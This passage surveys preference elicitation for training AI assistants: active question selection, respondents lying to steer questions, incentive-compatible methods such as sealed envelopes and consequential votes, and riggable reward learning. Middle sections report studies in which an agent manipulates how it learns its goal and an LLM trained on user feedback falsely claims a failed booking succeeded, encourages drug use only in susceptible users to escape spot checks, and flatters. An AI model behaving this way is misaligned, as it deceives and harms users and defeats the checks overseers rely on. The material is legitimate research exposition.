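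Ding and colleagues ask whose preferences most need better data. In their October 2026 paper, a small language model predicts how each simulated person would answer every question, and the developer can replace a fifth of these predictions with real answers. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, scores the replacement of a prediction approximately as

expected error × priority × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

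The method estimates the small model's expected error by comparing its prediction with those of three larger models. Suppose the small model gives an 80% chance that a patient will choose the direct reply. If the larger models also give 80%, the expected squared error is 0.16. If they give 30%, it is 0.46, so asking the patient is more useful. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two cases alike because the small model's prediction is the same in both.

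The other two terms decide whose errors matter most. The developer can give higher priority to a chosen group, such as patients who live far from a clinic. The parameter ρ (rho) controls how much to favour people whose preferences the data represents badly. A ρ of 1 gives them no extra weight. If ρ is −5, an improvement for someone whose data is 75% accurate counts about twice as much as the same improvement for someone at 90%.

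When the developer doubled the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated people, with ρ at 1, that tenth received over a third of the questions. The accuracy of their data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average accuracy across everyone fell. Lowering ρ to −5 removed some of the chosen group's gain and much of everyone else's loss.

These priorities made much less difference after training. When Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two of their datasets, no measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences varied by more than 0.13 percentage points. Choosing good questions mattered more. With real answers to a fifth of the questions, the method achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from real answers to all of them. Choosing the questions the small model was least certain about, with the same priorities, achieved 40–49%. The absolute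 gaps were small, however, and the method beat its closest competitor by at most about half a percentage point on average.

The simulated people had artificial preferences, so these experiments don't show how well the method would represent real patients. In a small human evaluation, 13 raters on average preferred the method's replies to those from random selection, but they judged whether each reply suited a written profile, not whether they liked it themselves.

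The method has two properties that are useful to an operator worried about lying. It keeps all the comparisons in the training data, with predicted answers where it has no real ones, so asking someone more questions makes her data more accurate without giving her more labels than anyone else. It also chooses the whole batch of questions before seeing any answers, so respondents can't steer later questions, a problem the next section covers.

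### How much one false answer can do

All of these methods assume that answers are honest apart from random noise. They therefore treat a deliberate lie as ordinary evidence and use it to decide what to ask next.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer as "consistent and noise-free". Its method finds the reply that one user likes best among 20 to 40 candidates. It needs few questions because each answer rules out every set of preference weights that would have led to the opposite choice. But a single false answer rules out the user's real weights. If her answers later contradict one another, the method falls back on the weights that fit them best. Assuming consistent, noise-free answers is much safer for someone choosing her own holiday destination than for an emergency doctor trying to change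 what other people see.

The formulas only partly support the idea that selecting informative questions gives each answer more influence and so makes lying more worthwhile. The analysis below is inferred from the model, not from experimental results.

How far a lie on the next question alone can move the operator's estimate depends on the selection rule. In the earlier example, if the patient changes her answer to question A, the choice between near-copies that uncertainty sampling picks, the estimate moves by about 0.05 standard errors. Changing her answer to question B, which D-optimal design picks, moves it by about 0.8, and changing her answer to question C would move it by about 1.0. An honest patient would rarely give the surprising answer to C, but a liar can give it whenever she likes.

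Over a whole survey, it depends on what the operator does with the savings. Suppose a patient is indifferent to directness, and the operator wants to estimate her weight on it with a standard error of 0.2. He can use questions in which the replies differ by 1 point of directness or by half a point:

| Difference in directness | Answers needed | Effect of one false answer | Effect of picking the direct reply 60% of the time instead of 50% |
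|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Half a point | 400 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The more informative questions double the effect of a single lie, because the operator asks fewer of them, but halve the effect of lying at a steady rate throughout the survey. If the operator asked 400 of these questions instead of stopping at 100, a single lie would move the estimate by 0.01, less than it does with the weaker questions.

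The leverage argument is stronger when many people vote on which of two replies should win. Suppose 100 others have voted and a stakeholder has the last vote. If each of the others had a 50% chance of choosing either reply, they will be tied about 8% of the time, and her vote will decide the result. If each had a 60% chance of choosing the direct reply, they will be tied only about 1% of the time. A rule that selects questions on which the group is evenly split will therefore select more votes that one false answer can decide.

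## Adapting the questions without rewarding false answers

A false answer can benefit a respondent before anyone trains a model on it. If the operator chooses each question based on the answers so far, a respondent who knows how the operator chooses can lie early on to get better questions later.

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) examines when respondents can gain by lying to change later questions, and how to prevent it. The paper is about economics experiments, where researchers pay people according to their choices and don't deceive them about the rules. The experimenter usually draws one question at random at the end and gives the respondent whatever she chose in it. If the list of questions is fixed, she has no reason to lie, because an answer matters only if the experimenter draws that question, and then the truth gets her what she prefers. But if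 her answers change which questions are on the list, she can gain more from a lie than she loses.

### Giving up one question to improve the next

Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3. To learn this belief, an experimenter asks her two questions. For each question, he gives her one unit of money to spend on tickets. A rain ticket pays one unit if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays one unit if it doesn't.

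In the first question every ticket costs 1. If she buys dry tickets, the experimenter infers that she thinks a dry day is more likely. To find out how much more likely she thinks it is, he raises the price of dry tickets to 4/3 in the second question and cuts the price of rain tickets to 2/3. If she buys rain tickets first, he does the reverse. At the end he picks one of the two questions at random and pays out on it.

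| First purchase | Value to her | Dry tickets she can afford in the second question | Value to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (the truth) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.6125 |
| Rain (a lie) | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.675 |

By lying, she loses 0.4 on the first question but gains 0.525 on the second. The experimenter concludes that she puts the chance of rain between 1/2 and 2/3. If she had answered honestly, he would have concluded that she puts it below 1/3. Her two answers don't contradict each other, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the lie.

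Anyone who puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5 gains from the same lie, and anyone who puts it between 0.5 and 0.8 gains from the opposite lie. People who are more certain would lose more on the first question than they would gain on the second. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.1 gets 0.7875 by telling the truth and 0.725 by lying. If the experimenter paid only for the second question, lying on the first would cost nothing, and everyone except a person at exactly 0.5 would gain from it.

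Adaptive exams have a similar weakness. *Optimal Adaptive Testing* considers a candidate who deliberately does badly on one question to make the rest of the test easier. In the journal version, Deb and Stewart show that the examiner is sometimes better off setting less informative tasks.

It is less clear how many people would notice such an opportunity. A registered experiment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Personalized Interventions*, is designed to measure this. Participants receive a token of known value, fill in a list of prices for it, and then choose between two options. In some of the seven groups, those options depend on what the participant reported.

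### Waiting for a better offer

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list. The respondent chooses between a lottery ticket and a sure amount of money, which rises from one question to the next. The amount at which she switches to the money shows what the ticket is worth to her. The experimenter can ask fewer questions by stopping as soon as the respondent switches, but then the respondent can raise the offers by continuing to choose the ticket.

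Suppose the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, and the offers rise in steps of 10 cents to a maximum of 100. If she accepts 50, she ends up with something worth 50 cents whichever question the experimenter draws. If she rejects 50 and accepts 60, she will probably still get the ticket, but she gets 60 cents if he draws the last question, so waiting can only help her.

| Offer she accepts | Expected value if he draws any question with equal chance | Expected value if the chance of payment falls by two thirds at each step |
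|---|---|---|
| 50 cents (the truth) | 50.0 | 50.000 |
| 60 cents | 51.7 | 50.041 |
| 70 cents | 52.9 | 50.027 |
| 80 cents | 53.8 | 50.014 |
| 100 cents | 55.0 | 50.003 |

If each question is equally likely to be chosen, she does best by holding out for the last offer. So does everyone else who values each extra cent equally, whatever the ticket is worth to them, so the experimenter learns nothing about the ticket's value from their answers.

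Under the rule in the last column, the experimenter pays the accepted amount for certain if the respondent accepts the first offer, with probability 1/3 if she accepts the second, 1/9 if the third, and so on. Otherwise she gets the ticket. Waiting for a higher offer reduces her chance of being paid it, and she does best by stopping one step late. The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting one step from her answer. Echenique and Prasad prove more generally that the respondent's true value lies within the two steps below the offer she accepts.

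The respondent is still lying, and the experimenter can recover the truth only because he knows how she will lie. He must know what kind of utility function she has, and she must calculate correctly. In the example, she would have to notice a gain of 0.04 cents.

The theorem also requires the chance of payment to fall steeply. With ten equal steps, each chance must be less than a twentieth of the one before, even in the most favourable case. A third was enough in the example because the respondent there values each extra cent equally. The usual random draw, in which the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, doesn't meet this condition.

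### Searching by halves

The number of questions in a rising list grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is the error the experimenter will accept. A binary search needs only about log(1/ε) questions. The experimenter first offers the middle amount, then moves to the middle of the upper half if the respondent rejects it, or of the lower half if she accepts it. Three questions are enough for a list of seven amounts, and ten for a list of a thousand.

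Paying for a randomly drawn question gives her a strong reason to lie in a binary search. Suppose the amounts run from 10 to 70 cents and the ticket is worth 30 cents to her. If she answers honestly, she accepts 40, rejects 20 and accepts 30, and her payoff averages 33.3 cents. If she pretends that the ticket is worth 50, she rejects 40 and then accepts 60 and 50, and her payoff averages 46.7 cents.

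Echenique and Prasad solve this by ignoring the route and paying only according to the amount where the search ends, with the same steeply falling chances as before. The respondent then faces the same choice as in the rising list, so the experimenter can apply the same correction to her answer.

However, a finer list weakens the incentive, a problem Echenique and Prasad don't discuss. Even for people who value each extra cent equally, the chance of payment has to more than halve at every step to keep them from stopping more than one step late. On a list of 100 amounts, a respondent who accepts the 51st would receive it less than once in 500 trillion sessions, so she might reasonably conclude that her answer doesn't matter.

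### Counting the questions that a truthful method needs

Echenique and Prasad also study preferences more complex than a single price. They set two requirements for a method of questioning. If the respondent is honest, the method should estimate her preferences to within an error of ε. She should also gain no more than a small amount τ (tau) by lying, as under approximate strategyproofness. Both requirements may fail with a small probability. The number of questions a method needs to meet both is its incentive-compatible learning complexity. Economists call a procedure "incentive-compatible" if it gives people no reason to misreport.

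One way to avoid rewarding false answers is to include every option in the comparisons. Suppose the health assistant in the illustration served only the patient. The operator could ask her to compare caution levels 0 and 1, then compare her choice with 2, and so on up to 10, and give her the last level she chose. If she wants 3 and prefers levels closer to 3, lying gains her nothing, because a false answer can only eliminate a level she likes better than the one she keeps.

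This takes ten comparisons for one scale of eleven levels. But if the assistant had five features with eleven levels each, there would be 161,051 possible assistants to compare. Each extra feature multiplies that number by eleven, so the number of questions grows exponentially. Echenique and Prasad prove that going through every option works for a broad class of preferences, roughly those that favour mixtures over extremes, and leaves nothing to gain from lying. They say a faster method would probably need to assume much more about people's preferences, but they don't prove that general preferences require this many questions.

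Beliefs about uncertain events have enough structure for a faster method. A binary search on the probability of each outcome in turn takes about n log(n/ε) questions for n outcomes, but it rewards false answers if the respondent receives what she chose in the last question. She can claim to be almost certain of the last outcome, so that the experimenter then offers her a choice between a ticket that pays a prize if that outcome occurs and a sure amount nearly as large as the prize. She gains by doing this and taking the sure amount whatever she believes, so the experimenter can't infer her beliefs from her answers. Shuffling the outcomes doesn't help, because she can wait to see which one comes last.

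Echenique and Prasad solve this with the spherical scoring rule, which attaches a bet to every possible belief. If the belief gives the outcomes probabilities β₁ to βₙ (beta), the bet pays the following amount when outcome i occurs:

βᵢ / √(β₁² + … + βₙ²)

A person who cares only about her expected payment likes the bet attached to her own belief best, and likes other bets less as they get further from it. For the respondent who puts the chance of rain at 0.3, some of the bets look like this:

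| Chance of rain in the belief | Pays if it rains | Pays if it is dry | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.994 | 0.729 |
| 0.3 (her own) | 0.394 | 0.919 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 0.832 | 0.555 | 0.638 |

The algorithm uses these bets as its questions:

1. Start with every possible belief.
2. Pick two of the remaining beliefs that differ in a randomly chosen direction.
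3. Ask the respondent to choose between the bets attached to them.
4. Discard every belief that doesn't fit her choice, and repeat.
5. After the last question, wait for the outcome and pay her according to the bet she chose.

By the last question, the remaining beliefs are close together, so both bets it offers are close to the belief she has claimed to hold. If she has steered the search towards a belief that isn't hers, she has to choose between two bets that are each worth less to her than those she would have reached by answering honestly.

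The number of questions grows no faster than a constant times

n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

where n is the number of outcomes, ε is the allowed error and τ is the most she can gain by lying. The error is half the sum of the differences between her real probabilities and the estimated ones. Ignoring constants, this is √n log n times as many questions as the method she could exploit. Trying everything would mean searching about (n/ε)ⁿ beliefs, which is ten billion for five outcomes and an error of 0.05.

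If the experimenter runs the algorithm until the error is at most ε, a respondent can gain no more than 2ε²/n² by lying, where n is the number of outcomes. For two outcomes and an error of 0.02, that is 0.0002, on bets that never pay more than 1. If he runs it until the error is below ε/3, the answers of a respondent who lies to maximise her payment will still be within ε of her real belief.

These guarantees assume that people understand the payments and respond to them as the theory predicts. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) report that the most popular rules for paying people to report their beliefs discourage truth-telling in practice. The next section discusses this problem.

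### Fixing the paid question in advance

A simpler defence is to choose the question that counts before the respondent answers any. *Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) does this with sealed envelopes. Each participant takes an envelope containing one real choice between two options and keeps it closed while she answers questions. The researchers tell her that her answers are instructions to them. At the end, they open the envelope and give her the option her instructions select. Her answers can still influence which questions come next, but they can't change the one in the envelope.

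In the binary search over seven amounts, the experimenter could randomly choose one of the seven and seal it in an envelope. Three answers are enough to show what she would choose at every amount, assuming she prefers more money to less. If the ticket is worth 30 cents to her, she earns 44.3 cents on average by answering honestly. Pretending it is worth 50 cents, which was very profitable before, now earns her 42.9.

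Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 80 students with questions that obviously depended on earlier answers. Each student stated the prize that would make two lotteries equally attractive, which then became a prize in the next question. If the researchers had drawn one of these questions for payment, students could have inflated their early answers to be offered larger prizes later.

Johnson and colleagues couldn't know in advance which questions each student would reach, and this caused two problems. First, a student's answers might not settle the choice in her envelope, in which case she made the choice on the spot. This happened with one of the nine envelopes they opened for payment. Second, a student might realise that a question couldn't be in her envelope, and then she would have no reason to answer it carefully. To prevent this, the researchers used pilot studies to predict the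 likely questions, and told students that the envelopes included a prize of more than €3,000.

In a separate comparison with 51 students, those with envelopes picked a plainly inferior lottery an average of 1.00 times out of two, compared with 1.42 times under the usual random payment. This suggests that envelopes help people think about the choice in front of them, although students with envelopes still chose wrongly half the time. The comparison doesn't show whether envelopes prevent steering, because the questions didn't depend on earlier answers.

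An operator could also fix all of the questions in advance so no one can steer them, but this gives up the efficiency of adaptive questions. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* found that adaptive questions gave estimates about twice as accurate as those from established methods in simulations, and were also faster and more accurate in a survey of 2,000 people in the United States.

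An operator loses less by using fixed questions when people's preferences are unstable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated respondents whose moral preferences changed as they answered. When the changes were drastic and the questions involved many features, adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers that no longer applied. Adaptive methods also lost their advantage when answers were very noisy.

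### When the reward is the assistant itself

Echenique and Prasad don't discuss AI training, where respondents may care more about the finished system than about any payment. Whether their results apply there depends on the condition that makes trying everything work, which is that a respondent likes the outcome better when the operator's estimate of her preferences is closer to the truth.

A user will probably answer truthfully if the assistant serves only her. She also has less reason to steer the questions than a participant in a laboratory experiment, because the questions themselves earn her nothing. An early lie could help her only by leading to a better final estimate, as in the office-supplies game, and a better estimate would also benefit the operator.

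The condition fails if several people share the assistant. When the operator averages their reports, the pharmacist still does better by reporting 2 instead of 5, even if the operator fixed all the questions in advance and sealed them in an envelope.

The operator can't always correct for the patient's lie either. The other two reports sum to 15, so anyone in her position who wants a setting of 5 or less should report 0. An operator who sees that 0 can't tell which of those settings the person wants.

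The spherical scoring rule also doesn't carry over, for a different reason. An experimenter can use it to score a rain forecast after finding out whether it rained, but no later event will show how cautious an assistant ought to be.

Some ways of combining answers, such as taking the median, remove the reason to exaggerate on a single scale. Adaptive questioning can restore that reason. Suppose an operator sets separate caution levels for medicines and chest pain, both starting at 5. He first asks everyone about both topics, but he can run a detailed second round on only one. He picks the topic with the wider spread of answers and sets its caution level to the median of the second-round answers. The other topic stays at 5.

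| Topic | Patient wants | Pharmacist wants | Doctor wants | Spread | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Chest pain | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If everyone is honest, chest pain gets the second round and moves to 6, which leaves the patient one point from her ideal on chest pain and two on medicines. If she claims in the first round to want 0 for medicines, the spread on that topic rises to 6 and medicines get the second round instead, where she can answer honestly. Medicines then move to 4, chest pain stays at 5, and she is one point from her ideal in total. The doctor loses the two points that the patient gains. The doctor could have prevented this by claiming to want 4 for medicines, which is less caution than the doctor really wants, because that would have reduced the spread and sent the second round back to chest pain.

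Neither lie would work if the operator chose the topic before the first round, or at random, but they would then sometimes spend the second round on a topic where people already agree. Choosing questions in batches, as Ding and colleagues do, is only a partial defence if there are several batches, because stakeholders can use their answers to one batch to influence the next.

People can also mislead a learner by changing facts about themselves. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) studies a learner that chooses which people's cases to have labelled when those people may have altered their details to get a better outcome. The learner may then request labels that provide little information.

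### When the learner gains from the answers

A learning system, like the respondents, can benefit from particular answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its goal from people while acting on what it has learned so far. The agent scores higher when people give it a goal that is easier to achieve.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and is easy to achieve, while success as a doctor is worth only 1. The child adopts whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Whether she can influence what she learns depends on what she knows about her parents:

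- If she knows that they agree, but not on which career, the process is **uninfluenceable**. The answer is already a fact about the world, and asking only reveals it.
- If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the process is **unriggable**. Whichever parent she asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half. But she can still influence the result, because when the parents disagree, her choice of parent determines her career.
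- If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", the process is **riggable**. She chooses her own career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still have very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to win a chess game, playing white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

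They trained simple agents on a small grid where money, a stethoscope and the two parents each occupied a square. Collecting the money was worth 10 to a banker, collecting the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. Even when the agent knew that she would say "banker", it walked over to ask her before collecting the money, because it could count the money at full value only after hearing her answer. It scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have scored by going straight to the money.

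When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and expected a score of 4.9. By the correct standard it scored −0.1, while an agent that went straight for the stethoscope scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues replace the answers the agent gets with those it would have got under some fixed default behaviour. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope can't change a note that someone wrote an hour ago, but if the note will be written an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. They make the second case safe by telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

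This works only if the designers can specify the default, and what counts as asking a parent, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This seriously limits an operator who wants to correct mistakes as he finds them.

The question-selection rules in the previous section mostly avoid this incentive. Expected information gain favours questions that should reduce uncertainty, whichever way the answers go. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule also can't expect, under its own model, to push its average belief in a chosen direction. But that model may be wrong. If respondents choose the cautious reply more often under one wording than another, and the model doesn't account for this, the learner's choice of wording affects the result.

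Training the assistant itself creates a stronger incentive, because its reward depends directly on people's judgments. If developers collect all the comparisons and fit the reward model before training starts, the assistant can exploit errors in the reward model but can't change the comparisons. If they keep training it on new ratings of its latest replies, it can learn to produce replies that change how people rate it.

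Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the assistant learned to do so.

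Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to it. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. An operator who checked a random sample of its conversations would therefore see mostly good replies. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model.

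Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding safety examples to the training data, but this reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling.

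The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. They acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a study from the same year in which RLHF taught models to mislead real human evaluators. They expect hired annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because the system usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

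In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The flattery was widespread enough for users to notice it within days, unlike the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

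## Giving answers consequences for the person who answers

A participant with one of the sealed envelopes from the previous section has a good reason to tell the truth, because she takes home whatever her answers select. Economists apply the same idea to surveys about public projects and to sales at randomly drawn prices, and AI researchers have applied it to people who teach a machine by demonstration. Under these arrangements, a respondent who lies ends up with something she likes less. This is hard to arrange when her answer also affects other people.

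### Surveys that might change something

Governments often want to know how much people value things that aren't sold, such as cleaner air. They may ask people in a survey whether they would pay a certain amount of extra tax for it. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, call such a question consequential if the respondent believes that her answer might influence a decision she cares about. If she believes it can't, she expects every answer to leave her equally well off, so she has no incentive to tell the truth and economic theory gives no basis for predicting what she will say.

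A respondent who believes the survey matters can still gain by lying, as the pharmacist did when the operator averaged reports. The format that removes this gain is a single choice between two options, such as keeping the assistant's caution level at 5 or raising it to 7. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, set three further conditions:

- Extra votes for a proposal never make it less likely to go ahead.
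- If it goes ahead, everyone has to accept it and pay their share.
- The answers don't influence any other decision.

If a yes vote can only help a proposal and a no vote can only hurt it, nobody has a reason to vote against the option they prefer. This holds even if the vote is advisory, as long as the decision-maker is more likely to adopt a proposal that enough people support. It also holds if the vote has only some chance of counting, or if only a random sample of people votes.

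The second condition matters because people who can avoid paying have a reason to say yes too readily. If a charity asks people whether they would donate to a project, they can say yes to get the fundraising started and then let others pay. Carson and Groves expect people to say yes too readily to new products as well, because doing so may help get the products into shops. With existing products, people have a reason to pretend to be more sensitive to price than they are, because the seller may then cut it.

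The third condition fails if voters expect another proposal to follow. A voter who wants a small increase in school spending might vote against a large one, even if she prefers it to no increase, because she expects the school district to propose a smaller one later.

Other formats are easier to exploit:

| Format | How a false answer can pay |
|---|---|
| Choice among three or more options | She picks her second choice because her favourite is unlikely to win |
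| "How much would you pay at most?" | She overstates if the total decides whether the project goes ahead, and understates if the answers will set her bill |
| Several yes-or-no questions at different prices | She refuses a price she would accept because she has already seen a lower one |

However, a yes-or-no answer reveals less than a stated amount. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) cites a simulation in which 200 yes-or-no answers gave the same precision as about 125 answers to an open question about the amount.

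### A vote on baseball tickets

Carson and colleagues tested the theory at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2001. They recruited just over 400 visitors and asked them, in groups, to vote on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the record for consecutive baseball games played. Only one participant had ever seen such a stub before. The researchers varied what would happen if more than half of the group voted yes:

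| If the majority voted yes | Share voting yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got a stub | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% chance that everyone paid and got a stub | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% chance | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% chance | 44.0% | 50 |
| Nothing happened | 60.3% | 58 |
| Everyone got a stub, with an 80% chance of having to pay | 58.2% | 55 |
| Everyone got a stub, with a 20% chance of having to pay | 71.4% | 49 |

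As the theory predicts, the share of yes votes was about the same in the first four rows. It was higher when the vote had no effect, at 60% compared with 45% when the vote could count. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points, and differences of 10 points or more between the first four rows could also have gone undetected.

The last two rows show what happens when a vote also influences a second offer. Suppose a collector values the stub at $5. She should vote no if she would certainly have to pay $10. But if she would get the stub whether or not she paid, and had only a 20% chance of paying, it would cost her $2 on average, so she should vote yes. A researcher who concluded from her vote that the stub was worth $10 to her would be wrong, even though she responded sensibly to the offer.

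An earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor found that the chance of a vote counting did affect how people voted. Participants in Atlanta voted on whether to fund information booklets for poor people in New Mexico. Carson and colleagues suspect that some of them expected the booklets to get other funding, or thought a yes vote might encourage a fundraising drive, which would break the third condition. The published version of their own study, *Consequentiality*, extends the theory to people who don't simply maximise expected utility.

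The theory still assumes that people care only about what happens, not about how they voted. Chen and Schonger point out that someone with moral scruples may care about both. Suppose a pharmacist would gain 5 units of utility if the health assistant recommended her shop, but would feel 1 unit worse for voting for this, whether or not her vote counted. She would vote yes if her vote decided the matter. If it had only a one in ten chance of counting, her expected gain would be 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit she would lose, so she would vote no. An operator who asks ten moral questions and acts on one answer at random may therefore get different answers than if he asked one question and always acted on the answer.

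### How much people overstate when nothing is at stake

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the choices people make in hypothetical and real situations. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combined 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people say they would pay about twice what they actually pay. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found that telling people their answers could have consequences reduces the bias. Auctions did little better than ordinary votes.

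Carson and Groves think much of this research addresses the wrong question, because experiments in which people are told their answers won't matter show little about a government survey that people expect to influence policy. They also think it is misleading to compare a survey with voluntary donations, because people have reason to exaggerate in the survey and then to give less than the project is worth to them. The gap between the two is therefore larger than the error in either one. As evidence that surveys can work, they point out that polls taken shortly before elections usually predict the votes well.

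Their argument matters for AI developers because annotators often have no reason to think that a particular comparison will affect anything they care about. Developers therefore can't assume that annotators will favour the reply they would choose in real life. But the factor of two applies to amounts of money, and there is no reason to expect it in choices between chatbot replies.

Some researchers warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called cheap talk. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies that had tested such warnings and published their wording. Three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results. Carson and Groves object that a warning that other people lie can suggest to respondents, for example, that the product is disappointing or that nobody will really have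 to pay. They are more favourable to reminding respondents to check that they could afford what they agree to, which may make respondents answer more carefully.

It is also hard to convince people that a survey matters. Zawojska and Krawczyk report that survey scripts often fail to do so, and that people's belief in a survey's influence can depend on what they want from it. They also cite recent research suggesting that people who believe a survey has influence may stop answering for themselves. Someone who thinks her answer could impose a tax on everybody may consider what others can afford. For the health assistant, this might help if the operator wants people's views on a fair policy, but it would be a problem if he wants to know what each person would like for herself.

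### Naming a price

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, gives a single respondent a reason to state exactly what something is worth to her. She names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her stated maximum, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing. So her answer determines whether she buys, but not how much she pays.

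Suppose a month's use of a personal assistant is worth $6 to a patient, and every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely. If she says $9 and the price turns out to be $8, she has to pay $8 for something worth $6. If she says $3 and the price is $4, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off.

| Amount she names | When the false answer hurts her | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
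| $3 | Price between $3 and $6 | $1.35 |
| $5 | Price between $5 and $6 | $1.75 |
| $6 (the truth) | Never | $1.80 |
| $7 | Price between $6 and $7 | $1.75 |
| $9 | Price between $6 and $9 | $1.35 |

The respondent does best by telling the truth, but an answer that is off by $1 costs her only 5 cents on average, so someone who misunderstands the procedure may never notice the mistake.

Many people do misunderstand it. In an experiment published in 2014, the economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave participants a card they could exchange for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a randomly drawn offer was at least as high as this price, the participant received the offer; otherwise she received $2. The best answer was therefore $2, but only about one in six participants answered within a few cents of this on the first attempt. Cason and Plott concluded that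 many of the others had asked for more because they treated the task as an ordinary sale in which they would receive the price they named.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found a similar problem in experiments on the binarized scoring rule, a popular way of paying people to report probabilities. A more accurate report gives the participant a better chance of winning a fixed prize. The researchers told participants the true odds of an event and then asked for its probability, so participants only had to repeat the number to answer honestly. When participants had full information about how the payment worked, over 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants were truthful every time. The false reports tended to be too close to 50%. More people told the truth when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the payment.

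Carson and Groves describe another experiment, in which the researcher assigned each participant a value for the item. About half reported it truthfully, 41% understated it and 12% overstated it. These errors don't all go in the same direction as those in Cason and Plott's experiment, so an operator can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a standard amount. He can first test people's understanding by asking about something with a known value, like the $2 card. If most of them get that wrong, their answers about the assistant will be hard to interpret.

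Carson and Groves also doubt that the procedure can work in surveys about public policy. Respondents would have to believe that the government would discard useful information about what they are willing to pay and let a random draw decide.

Zawojska and Krawczyk tried to give a hypothetical question real consequences by linking it to a different purchase. They asked people in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in public spaces, and grouped those who named similar amounts. In the method they followed, called choice-matching, researchers then ask what people would pay for something actually on sale, and may replace a person's answer with that of someone else in her group. If people who value the panels similarly also value the second item similarly, each person does best to name the amount she would really pay for the panels.

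People named significantly higher amounts under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. If the method only removed hypothetical bias, the amounts would be expected to be lower. But open questions can also lead people to understate, for example if they think their answers will set the tax. The higher amounts could therefore be more accurate, but nobody knows what the panels were really worth to the people surveyed.

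### Computing a false demonstration

People can also express preferences by demonstrating a task to a machine. Fickinger and colleagues study this in their multi-principal assistance games, where one robot serves several people who want different things. Each person gives one demonstration. The robot doesn't observe their rewards directly, so it infers them from the demonstrations and then acts to maximise their sum.

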